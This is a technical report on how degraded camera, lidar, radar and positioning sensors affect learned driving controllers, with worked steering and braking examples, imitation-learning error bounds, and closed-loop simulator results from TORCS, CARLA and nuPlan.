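# Sensor degradation in learned driving controllers, and how TORCS and other simulators test for it

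## Learned driving controllers, their sensors and the simulators that test them

In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded its investigation of whether Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system detects when glare or airborne particles have degraded its view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) links this issue to nine crashes, one of them fatal.

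A learned driving controller, also called a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map sensor readings to steering, throttle and brake commands. Sensor degradation is any loss of quality in a sensor's output, from mild noise to complete loss of signal. A dirty lens, a lidar stuck on an old frame or a satellite position that is off by two metres can each send the car off the road, depending on the controller, the vehicle and the stretch of road.

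### The loop

Driving is a cycle. The sensors measure the road and the car's own motion, the controller turns the readings into commands, the car moves, and the sensors measure again from wherever the car now is. In its simplest form the cycle fits in three lines:

- o(t) = h(s(t)) + e(t)
- a(t) = π(o(t))
- s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the true state of the car and the road at step t, h(s) is what a perfect sensor would report, e is the sensor's error, o is the reading that reaches the controller, π is the controller, a is its command, and f is the physics of the car and the behaviour of surrounding traffic. The error appears only in the first line, but it also affects the next reading because it changes the command and therefore the car's movement. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, this cycle commonly runs 20 times a second, so a car doing 72 km/h travels one metre between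 readings.

Many current controllers output a path for the next few seconds, which a small conventional controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 test routes built on CARLA. The conventional controller steers towards a point about 4 metres along the planned path and sets throttle or brake to match the planned speed.

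The converter can spoil a sensor test. Bench2Drive's default version often discards the network's steering and aims at the next point on the prescribed route instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, switching this behaviour off cut the driving score of one network, UniAD, from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of another, VAD, hardly changed. (The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, so a full route with one collision with another vehicle scores 60.) Under the default setting, a camera fault in UniAD would probably have looked milder than it was, because the route point does not depend on the camera.

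### Two designs and two ways of training

In a modular design, one of two common ways to build these systems, a perception program turns raw readings into a description of lanes, objects and positions, and separate programs then predict, plan and control. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this design gives each part a clear objective and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. But they find the connections between modules brittle, since a perception module can score well on detection and still drop information the planner needs. Errors also pass from one module to the next, a weakness that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists alongside the design's advantages.

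The alternative is the end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor input into a command or path. In PilotNet, a research system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the network took the image from one front camera, shrunk to a patch about 200 pixels wide, and produced a path. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving between human takeovers by mid-2020. The boundary between the two designs has since blurred. UniAD, for example, keeps recognisable stages for detection, mapping and prediction but trains them together to improve the final plan.

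A modular system produces a list of objects, so a tester can check whether a fault removed a car from it. With a single network, the tester may have only the changed path to inspect.

In imitation learning, one of the two main ways to train a controller, engineers record the sensor readings and a human driver's actions, then adjust the network until its outputs match the driver's. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back there. The PilotNet team had this problem in an early test, in which a network steered a small wheeled robot along a path. They had already added images shifted sideways to mimic a vehicle that had strayed, but the robot still drifted off after a few tens of metres. It stayed on the path once they also added rotated images, each paired with the steering needed to correct the rotation. A steady error from a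 degraded sensor can expose the same weakness by carrying the car into positions that the training data barely cover.

In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. The reward might be the distance covered along the track minus a penalty for leaving it. Training favours behaviour that raises the expected total reward, normally the sum of γ^t r(t) over the drive, where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Training exposes the controller to the results of its own mistakes, which gives it some practice at recovering from them. Guan and colleagues nevertheless find that reinforcement learning is less common in this field than imitation, and most useful as an addition to it.

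Neither method prepares a controller for a dirty lens unless training includes dirty lenses or something similar. Unfamiliar images can also make driving worse when the camera is working properly. The PilotNet team tuned a demonstration car on a Las Vegas course during a rainy spell, and its driving got worse when the sun came out.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, which makes it the main sensor for lane markings, signs and traffic lights. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from the image. Low sun, darkness, fog and rain degrade the image.

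A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to a surface is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. Many echoes together form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional scatter of measured points. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) reports that lidar works in the dark and is accurate to centimetres. However, rain, fog and snow scatter and absorb the beam.

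Radar does much the same with radio waves, and it also measures an object's relative speed from the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). Bad weather affects radar far less than it affects the optical sensors, but radar's resolution is lower. Matos, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) also point out in *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* that waves bouncing off the surroundings can make radar detect objects that are not there.

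Satellite positioning systems such as GPS compute a receiver's position from the signals of at least four satellites. Atmospheric delays and reflections from buildings shift the computed position, so cars usually combine satellite positioning with an inertial unit. *A Review of Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inertial unit tracks motion over short periods by measuring acceleration and rate of turn.

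A wheel-speed sensor measures how fast a wheel is turning, and multiplying that rate by the tyre's radius gives an estimate of the car's speed. The *Review of Integrated Chassis Control Techniques for Automated Ground Vehicles* lists it among the sensors that help a car estimate its own state in real time. The estimate is accurate only while the tyre grips the road. If a wheel locks on ice, for example, the sensor reads zero even though the car is still sliding.

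Viktor and Kiss conclude that no single sensor gives reliable perception in all conditions, which is why most automated cars combine several (sensor fusion). Tesla's camera-only system is the prominent exception. Combining sensors helps most when they fail independently, so it helps less in thick fog, which degrades the camera and the lidar at the same time.

### Fault, error and failure

A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong value it produces, and a failure is the harmful outcome, although everyday speech treats the three words as one. If mud splashes onto a front camera's lens and hides a stationary car ahead, the mud is the fault. The controller's picture of the road now shows an empty lane, which is the error. The controller keeps the throttle open and hits the car, which is the failure.

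A sensor fault doesn't always cause an error, and an error doesn't always cause a crash. PilotNet's software crops the sky out of the image before the network receives it, so mud over that part of the lens would cause no error. If the hidden car is in a side road, there is an error but the drive continues safely. Testers will therefore overstate the danger if they count only faults, and miss errors that happened to be harmless in that run if they count only crashes.

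The literature uses "failure" in different ways. Matos and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientists Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, for whom a failure occurs when the service delivered departs from correct service. They apply it to the sensor, so an ultrasonic parking sensor "fails" when interference from its neighbours makes it report a wrong distance. If the service is the whole drive, the wrong distance is an error, one step short of failure. Their survey also doesn't count limitations as failures, so a parking sensor with a specified range of 2 metres has not failed when it misses an object 100 metres away. This distinction makes little difference to the car, because an object beyond the sensor's range is missing from its readings just as an object hidden by mud would be.

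### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds a controller recorded data, which its outputs cannot change, and scores those outputs, typically by how far the planned path is from the one a human drove. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it senses next.

If a knock turns a camera slightly, the lane may appear 20 cm to the left of its true position. An open-loop test records a path that is 20 cm off in every frame. In a closed-loop test, the car moves over, and it may then continue safely or clip a barrier. The open-loop score is the same in both cases. More generally, open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

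In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving methods and found no significant relation between path error on recorded data and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller path errors always went with better driving). The method with the smallest path error had the second-lowest driving score. Another open-loop score, which simulates the planned path for four seconds and checks for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score over eight methods. These samples are small, and the sensors were not degraded. Still, the results suggest that an open-loop test can help to sort candidates if it scores safety and progress and the final choice depends on a closed-loop test.

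Closed-loop scores need a baseline for comparison. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a dummy controller that ignored its sensor input, held a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points. It scored 48.57 on the ten-route subset, within five points of both UniAD and VAD under the default settings. If a controller that ignores its sensors does nearly as well as one that uses them, the test can reveal very little about the effects of sensor degradation.

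### Why testers use simulators

Bojarski and colleagues observe that road tests are slow, risky and hard to reproduce. Testing sensor faults makes all three problems worse, since the tester wants to observe crashes repeatedly. In a simulator, the tester can simply restart after a crash. The tester can also drive the same stretch with a clean camera and then a blurred one, starting the blur at the same bend each time and making it more severe with each run. Traffic can still differ between runs, and Wang and colleagues note that closed-loop scores vary a good deal, so a fair comparison also fixes the simulator's random choices or averages over many drives.

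A simulator's images differ from a real camera's. The PilotNet team tried to avoid this problem by replaying real video, warped to match the simulated car's position. In 2019 their scores in this replay kept rising while the car's driving on the road became less stable, because the network had learned to steer by distortions that the warping left in the images. Such a difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and in a real vehicle is called the simulation gap.

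Most of the evidence that follows comes from two open-source simulators, TORCS and CARLA. TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) is a racing game, begun in 1997, in which programmed drivers race one another. Researchers adopted it because they can change its code freely. CARLA simulates town driving with cameras, lidar, traffic and weather. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call it the most widely used platform for closed-loop testing.

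This report covers natural sensor degradation, including the effects of dirt, weather, wear, misalignment and lost data. People can also attack sensors, for example by shining a laser into a camera or broadcasting false satellite signals. The report considers attacks only as a worst case, because an attacker who picks the most damaging error of a given size shows how bad an accidental error of that size could be.

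A tester first works out how a wrong reading passes through the controller and the vehicle, since that determines which faults are worth trying. The tester then describes each fault in a fault model (its type, severity, onset and duration, and the sensors it affects together), sets up the simulator, and corrupts, delays or removes sensor data during a drive, which is called fault injection. Plotting driving performance against fault severity gives a severity curve. Rare crashes will not show up on this curve by chance, so the tester has to search for them. The next step is to train the controller to tolerate bad input and to add a degradation monitor, which checks on the road whether the sensors are still reliable enough to use, with a fallback such as slowing down, stopping safely or handing over to a driver. Finally, the tester checks the simulator against real sensors.

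## How a sensor error becomes a steering or braking failure

The controller may ignore a wrong reading, pass it on or amplify it. The resulting command acts on a heavy vehicle, whose motion averages out some errors and accumulates others. If the car leaves its usual line, the sensors produce readings that the training data may barely cover, and the controller's next commands can be worse than the one that caused the deviation. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger, because its duration, the car's speed and the controller's training matter at least as much. Even a very simple steering controller shows the effects of duration and speed.

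### A worked steering example

A car drives at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight lane. Its wheelbase L, the distance between the axles, is 2.7 m. The controller sets the angle of the front wheels, in radians, by a fixed rule:

- steering = −0.02 × measured offset − 0.325 × heading

The offset y is the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and the heading is the angle between the car and the lane. A car 1 m off centre steers 0.02 rad (about 1.1 degrees) back towards the centre, and the heading term straightens it before it overshoots.

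For the vehicle, the kinematic single-track model is enough. It merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores tyre slip, so the sideways acceleration is (v²/L) × steering and the sideways speed is v × heading. If e is the error in the measured offset, substituting the steering rule gives:

- y″ + b y′ + c y = −c e, where b = 0.325 v/L = 2.41 and c = 0.02 v²/L = 2.96

Here y′ and y″ are the sideways speed and acceleration. The equation describes a weight on a damped spring, except that the error moves the resting point from 0 to −e. Without damping, the weight would swing with a period of about 3.7 seconds. The damping ratio is 0.70, so the car returns to the centre with hardly any overshoot.

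*A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) uses the same vehicle model, but at 1 m/s, where the forces on the car are small. At 20 m/s, tyres slip and the steering takes time to move, so a real car responds later than the modelled one.

### Noise, drift and bias of the same size

Suppose the offset sensor makes a new, independent random error every 20 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The car responds too slowly to follow each error, so it effectively averages the readings over 2b/c = 1.6 seconds, or about 81 readings. Averaging 81 independent errors divides their standard deviation by 9, so the car's position varies with a standard deviation of only 0.055 m.

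Now let the error persist, so that its correlation with its own past fades over a time T (by a factor of 2.7 every T seconds). The standard deviation of the car's position becomes:

- 0.5 × √[ cT(1 + bT) / ( b(1 + bT + cT²) ) ]

With T = 1 second, the wander is 0.41 m, more than seven times what independent noise of the same size would cause. The wander disappears as T shrinks towards zero and approaches the full 0.5 m as T grows.

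With a constant bias, y′ and y″ are zero once the car has settled, so the equation reduces to y = −e and the car drives 0.5 m off centre. Different gains would not help, because c cancels out. The controller is holding the measured offset at zero, as designed, but the measurement is wrong. If the bias appears suddenly, the car overshoots to 0.52 m after about 2.6 seconds, then settles at 0.5 m.

| Error in the measured offset (0.5 m) | Resulting movement of the car |
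|---|---|
| Independent, redrawn every 20 ms | 0.055 m |
| Correlated over 0.1 s | 0.17 m |
| Correlated over 0.5 s | 0.34 m |
| Correlated over 1 s | 0.41 m |
| Correlated over 5 s | 0.48 m |
| Constant bias | 0.50 m |

(For the random errors, both the 0.5 m and the movement are standard deviations.)

In every row, a 0.5 m error initially changes the steering by the same 0.01 rad, so an open-loop test that compared commands frame by frame would rate all six errors about equally harmful.

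A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Independent noise always moves the car much less than that. A normally distributed error correlated over 1 second puts the car over one of the lines about 2.7% of the time. The constant bias moves the car most in the table but still leaves it 0.4 m inside the line, because the bias stays at 0.5 m, whereas a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m is sometimes well over 1 m.

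Heading errors also shift the car by about 16 m per radian, the ratio of the two gains (0.325/0.02). A camera mounted one degree off would hold the car 0.28 m from the centre.

Learned planners show a similar pattern. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the acceleration and steering commands of five planners in the nuPlan driving simulator, using either independent noise or noise correlated over half a second. At the highest noise level, independent noise cut the score of PlanTF, an imitation-trained planner, from 84.27 to 51.97 out of 100, and correlated noise cut it to 42.69. Diffusion Planner, also trained by imitation, fell from 89.87 to 63.40 with independent noise and to 52.90 with correlated noise. The correlated noise did more damage even though, going by the paper's parameters, its standard deviation was only about half as large. Because the noise was added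 after the controller, the experiment tests the vehicle's response and the recovery, but not how the controller responds to a bad sensor reading.

How closely simulated correlation times match real sensors is a separate problem, which requires recorded sensor logs.

### Frozen and late readings

A biased sensor still responds when the car moves, so the controller keeps correcting, but towards the wrong target. A frozen sensor gives the controller no feedback about the car's movement, and if every reading freezes, a controller without memory repeats its last command indefinitely.

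If that command is 0.01 rad, the same small angle as before, the sideways acceleration is 148 × 0.01 = 1.48 m/s². A car that was driving straight along the lane centre drifts sideways by half the acceleration times the time squared, so it uses up its 0.9 m margin in √(2 × 0.9/1.48) = 1.1 seconds and is 3 m off centre after 2 seconds. The bias and the freeze start with the same command, but the controller can correct it only under the bias.

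The effect of a freeze also depends on where it happens. A bend with a radius of 270 m needs 0.01 rad of steering, so a car whose wheels freeze straight ahead as it enters the bend also reaches the line after 1.1 seconds. On a straight road, the same freeze might do no harm for a long time.

Late readings leave the loop intact but make it correct an offset that the car no longer has. If both the offset and the heading arrive τ seconds late, there is a delay at which the car weaves from side to side with constant amplitude, and beyond it each swing is larger than the last. Putting a steady weave of angular frequency ω into the delayed equation gives two conditions:

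- ω⁴ = b²ω² + c²
- τ = arctan(bω/c)/ω

At 20 m/s, ω is 2.65 rad/s and the critical delay is 0.43 seconds. At 40 m/s, b doubles and c quadruples, which raises ω to 5.31 rad/s and lowers the critical delay to 0.21 seconds. In both cases the car covers 8.6 m during the delay. With fixed steering gains, the car's path in this model depends on distance travelled, not time, so any limit measured in seconds halves when the speed doubles. The car with frozen wheels likewise crosses the line after 22 m at any speed. A delay of 0.2 seconds is less than half the critical delay at 20 m/s but nearly all of it at 40 m/s, which is one reason to reduce steering gains as speed rises.

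Speed had a similar effect in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), which compares methods for small-scale racing cars. A planner that chose higher speeds completed laps at every level of tyre grip when it knew the car's true position. With an estimated position, it completed laps only at friction coefficients up to 0.6. A slower planner completed laps at every level.

Designers can also err by leaving the delay out of their calculations. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) simulates a lane-keeping supervisor, a program that overrides unsafe steering. The version designed for zero delay let the car enter unsafe situations. When the design included the delay but no advance knowledge of the road's curvature, the method could not guarantee safety from any starting state.

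For a learned controller, the limit has to be found by experiment. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, delayed the commands of a single-camera network in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, versions of the network completed 91.65% to 100% of their runs. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds they completed only 0% to 8.35%. These failures occurred at much shorter delays than in the worked example, but the test also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, which may explain part of the difference.

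*SWIFT* (2026) reports a much gentler decline for a path-planning network, but the test was open-loop, so a late plan could not carry the car off course. The network scored 90.8 out of 100 with an up-to-date view of the scene. With no newer images to correct that view, it scored 87.8 when the view was 1.5 seconds old and 83.8 at 2 seconds.

Real delays can reach this range. In a road test described in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the network DriveVA computed its plans within a 1.2-second deadline, but the median total delay, including getting the images in and the plan out, was 1.50 seconds. At 20 m/s the car travels 30 m in that time. A fast low-level controller can still follow the old path if it has fresh position data, but that path does not account for a pedestrian who has stepped out since.

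### Controllers without fixed gains

The rule in the worked example shows its two gains directly, and some learned controllers are almost as transparent. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained TORCS controllers written as short programs. One of their accelerator programs adds three terms: 3.97 times the gap between a target engine speed and the latest reading, 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps, and 48.79 times the fall in the reading since the previous step.

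A constant bias in the engine-speed reading cancels out of the last term, so the program multiplies it by about 4 in total. The program multiplies an error in the newest reading alone by about 53, roughly 13 times as much, although the car's inertia then averages much of that brief error away. The program also switches between two target speeds depending on whether the car is almost exactly on the track's centre line, so a tiny position error there can change the acceleration abruptly.

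A neural network has no fixed gains. Their part is played by its local sensitivity, the change in the command for a small change in one input, with everything else held still:

- change in steering ≈ sum over all inputs i of (∂steering/∂oᵢ) × eᵢ

A tester can estimate each sensitivity by slightly changing one reading and recording the new command. In the worked example, the sensitivity to the offset is 0.02 rad per metre everywhere. In a network, it may be close to zero on a straight road and large in a bend, so a critical delay or tolerable bias measured in one place doesn't apply to another. For an image, the errors of thousands of pixels can also cancel or reinforce one another. The approximation only holds for small errors. For a large error, such as a half-covered lens, the tester has to apply the whole fault and observe how the network responds.

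Sensor errors also affect some driving tasks more than others. When Weng and Yun shrank their network's input image to three quarters of its usual width and height, the network ran many more red lights but crossed lane markings about as often as before. A lane is still visible in a coarse image, but a traffic light covers few pixels. A controller with a blurred camera image might therefore pass a lane-keeping test but run red lights.

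If the network outputs a path, the gains of the conventional controller that follows the path also affect the resulting steering or braking error. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses these gains as one of the factors that determine how far imitation errors spread.

### Braking too late

In steering, errors of opposite sign can cancel out over a second or two. Braking is less forgiving, because distance lost at the start cannot be regained once the car is braking as hard as it can. With speed v, maximum braking a, a delay of τ seconds and an obstacle first seen at distance d:

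- stopping distance = v²/(2a) + vτ
- impact speed = √( v² − 2a(d − vτ) ), if the car cannot stop in time

At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 7 m/s² of braking, the car needs 64 m to stop even with no delay. If a degraded sensor first detects the obstacle at 50 m, the car hits it at √(900 − 700) = 14 m/s. A half-second delay before braking uses up 15 m of that distance and raises the impact speed to 20 m/s, which doubles the impact energy because energy rises with the square of speed.

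An error in the measured distance can do less damage if it shrinks as the car approaches an obstacle. A controller that keeps adjusting its braking to v²/(2 × measured distance) would stop exactly at the obstacle if the measurements were correct. If the car starts 100 m away at 30 m/s and the sensor always reads 2 m too far, the car hits the obstacle at 4.2 m/s. If the sensor instead reads 10% too far, the error starts at 10 m but shrinks as the gap closes. The controller brakes a little harder towards the end, and the car hits the obstacle at only about 0.6 m/s. Planning to stop 3 m short of the obstacle would prevent both collisions.

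When a sensor misses an object intermittently, the longest gap in detection matters more than the average detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Apollo, an open-source driving system, by deleting objects from its view in simulation. The car followed another vehicle, moving at 7, 10 or 15 m/s, up to a red light. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at low detection rates. A missed-detection rate averaged over a whole drive doesn't show how long the gaps were.

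Their test with a jaywalking pedestrian had a different weak point. Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated them as a new object. Without a track it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not foresee that their paths would cross. As the probability of losing track approached one half, the car failed to brake. Random errors in the pedestrian's position, by contrast, made little difference to safety. (In a similar test with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so that case can't show how much position error it tolerates.)

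Old information is particularly harmful in emergencies. *SWIFT* combines a slowly updated description of the scene, between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old, with features from the current images. Without the current features, its success rate in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88.33% to 61.67%.

### Braking for an object that is not there

The opposite error is a false detection, such as a radar reflection that looks like a stopped car. It has no effect when the car would have braked anyway. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives the example of a traffic cone that the car has a one-in-three chance of avoiding. Hard braking is the right choice at those odds, so a faulty reading that makes the collision look certain doesn't change the decision.

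On an open road, a car that brakes for a false object risks being hit from behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² for one second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The gap between them shrinks by 10.5 m. If the false object lasts only a single 50-millisecond frame, the gap shrinks by about half a metre, but if it persists and the car brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 m. A driver following 30 m behind, which is one second at that speed, would avoid a collision after the one-second braking but hit the car if it stopped.

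Braking only after several frames agree reduces false alarms but delays braking for real obstacles. At 20 frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes nearly half a second, and in the earlier example that delay raised the impact speed from 14 to about 20 m/s. A tester who tunes a controller to reduce one of these errors therefore needs to measure the other as well.

Common scoring rules make false braking easy to miss. In *V-Max*, a paper on a framework for training and testing driving controllers, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) explain that the nuPlan rules don't blame a car hit from behind. A count of at-fault collisions will therefore understate the harm from false braking. In many tests, though, the surrounding traffic replays recorded movements and cannot brake in response, so it may hit a slowing car that a real driver would have avoided. Counting all collisions in these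 tests may overstate the harm.

### How errors compound

A network trained by imitation has few examples of recovery in its training data, so one mistake can make the next more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much a controller's mistakes can add up. If the controller picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's own drives, and each step costs at most 1, then its expected cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives this informally. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the controller never recovers, it incurs the maximum cost at each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying this probability by the number of remaining steps and summing over all t gives at most T²ε.

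A 50-second drive at 20 steps a second has T = 1,000. If ε is one in ten thousand, about one drive in ten contains a mistake. The bound is 100 lost steps per drive, but the sum is about 48, roughly half as many, because a mistake comes halfway through on average.

The bound is lower if the car can get back on course. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a bound of uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action adds at most one second of trouble (u = 20), the drive above loses at most 2 steps instead of 100. But if one wrong action can put the car over an edge, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no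 lower than before.

This better bound also depends on ε being small in the states that the learned controller reaches, and good driving by the expert doesn't ensure that. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. Once the training data included the expert's steering for situations the controller had driven into, the falls stopped within 15 rounds of training.

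Ross and Bagnell's error rate ε applies to clean readings on the expert's line, so sensor degradation makes it unreliable. A dirty lens can make the input unfamiliar while the car is still in the middle of the lane. A lasting fault does this at every step, so the controller may also have to recover using the same bad readings that sent it off course.

Steering is continuous, so a network almost never produces exactly the expert's angle. By a strict count, nearly every action is then a mistake, and the T²ε bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The result covers smooth, deterministic imitators in specially constructed worst cases, so it doesn't predict that an ordinary lane-keeping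 network will behave this way. The paper also proves that plain imitation avoids this exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the normal path.

A tester can measure whether errors grow in practice. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed single actions of simulated robot arms in twelve tasks and fitted the later deviation to e^(λj), where j counts the steps and a positive λ means growth. In most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the controller replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. By comparison, the steering loop in the worked example halves a disturbance about every 0.6 seconds. The robot-arm results may not hold for cars, but the same measurement would work for a driving controller after a single corrupted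 reading.

### Recovery from a disturbed start

Charraut and colleagues directly tested how well driving controllers recover from disturbances. They randomly disturbed the car's path during the first second (ten time steps) of 294 recorded traffic scenes, then let each controller continue. One controller was trained by imitation, another by reinforcement learning, and the third, PDM, followed hand-written rules. A scene counted as completed if the car did not collide, leave the road or run a red light.

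| Driver | Start | Completed | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Normal | 84.64% | 8.87% | 5.8% |
| Imitation | Disturbed | 35.15% | 32.76% | 27.64% |
| Reinforcement learning | Normal | 97.40% | 1.70% | 0.74% |
| Reinforcement learning | Disturbed | 94.50% | 3.00% | 1.70% |
| Rule-based (PDM) | Normal | 93.50% | 4.40% | 1.70% |
| Rule-based (PDM) | Disturbed | 91.5% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

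The imitation driver went from completing most scenes to failing in nearly two thirds of them. The other two drivers' failure rates rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points, although the reinforcement-learning driver's rate still about doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%.

All three drivers always had perfect information about the road and traffic. The test therefore covers only the last stage, when the car is already in the wrong place and has to get back. A driver that also had a faulty sensor would probably do worse. The imitation driver's collapse may also make imitation look weaker than it is. Charraut and colleagues put most of their tuning effort into the reinforcement-learning driver, and suggest that limited tuning explains the imitation driver's poor results in their standard benchmark.

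The noise test by Canevaro and colleagues gave a similar result with better-developed imitation planners. These planners had trained on disturbed positions, yet their scores still fell far more than that of CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning. CaRL's score fell only from 93.87 to 88.40 under the strongest independent noise and to 87.08 under the strongest correlated noise. A plausible explanation is that CaRL had practised recovering from its own mistakes. However, its reward also closely matched the benchmark's scoring, and Canevaro and colleagues leave open how much each contributed to its advantage.

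## How real driving sensors fail, and how to write those failures down as test cases

Real sensor faults are more complicated than the one in the steering example, which was a single error with a size and a duration. Fog, for instance, shortens a lidar's range, adds false points close to the car and leaves droplets on the cover that can outlast the fog. To reproduce such a fault, a tester needs to know its physical cause, how it changes the sensor data and, if somebody has measured it, how large the change is.

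### Cameras

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed 26 camera faults, going part by part from the lens to the image processor. Most alter the image, but a few, such as water in the camera body, can prevent the camera from producing one. They simulated many of these faults on street photographs, in 130 variants, and ran six car-detection networks on the altered photographs. The table shows results for two of the networks that use a single camera. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses cars or reports cars that are not there.

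| Simulated fault | FastBox | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 88 |
| Dirt on the lens, average of 36 patterns | 86 | 86 |
| Dirt on the lens, worst pattern | 78 | 78 |
| Scratched lens, worst of 16 patterns | 68 | 60 |
| Raindrops on the lens, average of 5 patterns | 71 | 67 |
| Raindrops on the lens, worst pattern | 38 | 21 |
| Colour fringes, mild | 23 | 56 |
| Colour fringes, strong and blurred | 1 | 7 |

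The results for dirt and rain depend heavily on the images Ceccarelli and Secci overlaid on the photographs, and five raindrop patterns are a small sample. The colour results are more surprising. Colour fringes appear when the image processor stops correcting for the way a lens bends each colour differently. A failed colour filter leaves the shapes in the image intact, but it pushed the scores of all four single-camera networks below 10. None of them had trained on images with altered colours. Scattering 500 dead pixels over the image lowered no network's score by more than about 4 points.

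Low sun drives part of the sensor to maximum brightness, which erases the detail there. It also reflects between the lens elements, which leaves a line of coloured spots called flare. Simulated flare alone lowered the single-camera networks' scores by 27 to 32 points. Condensation and ice form a translucent or opaque layer on the lens, and all six networks did badly when the layer covered much of the view.

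The best recent evidence on real water drops comes from an outdoor test site that the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran from January 2022 to March 2024. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes a day there when hours of light rain followed a violent downpour. The camera's sharpness held steady for the first half hour of light rain. Then drops began to form on its window, and sharpness at times fell below its level during the downpour. One fault can also begin as another ends. On a different morning, the camera overexposed the white parts of its target as fog cleared and the light changed.

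The camera catalogue covers frozen and dropped frames only briefly. It mentions that the image may freeze if the correction for a wide-angle lens fails, and Ceccarelli and Secci excluded every fault that produces no image from their detection tests. *AVFI*, by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, comes closer to covering these faults with a fault-injection tool for CARLA that can delay, lose or reorder the data passing between components. The tool can also hold back the controller's output for a set number of frames and then replay or discard it, which is the same kind of fault as a frozen camera, but on the output side.

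### Lidar

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In the standard model, the echo strength from distance r is:

- I(r) = I₀ × β_back × e^(−2βr)

Here I₀ is the strength of the emitted pulse, β_back is the share of light that the fog scatters back, and β is the fraction of light lost per metre. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) measured β at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre in two heavy-fog recordings on a test track. It takes the usable range to be the distance at which 2% of the light remains, which is 3.912/β, or about 17 to 19 m. (The paper calls this the 5% distance, but 5% remains at 3.0/β, or about 14 m.) With β at 0.21, an echo from 10 m away has 1.5% of its clear-air strength, and one from 18 m has 0.05%. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 29 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time for an obstacle that its lidar first detects at 18 m.

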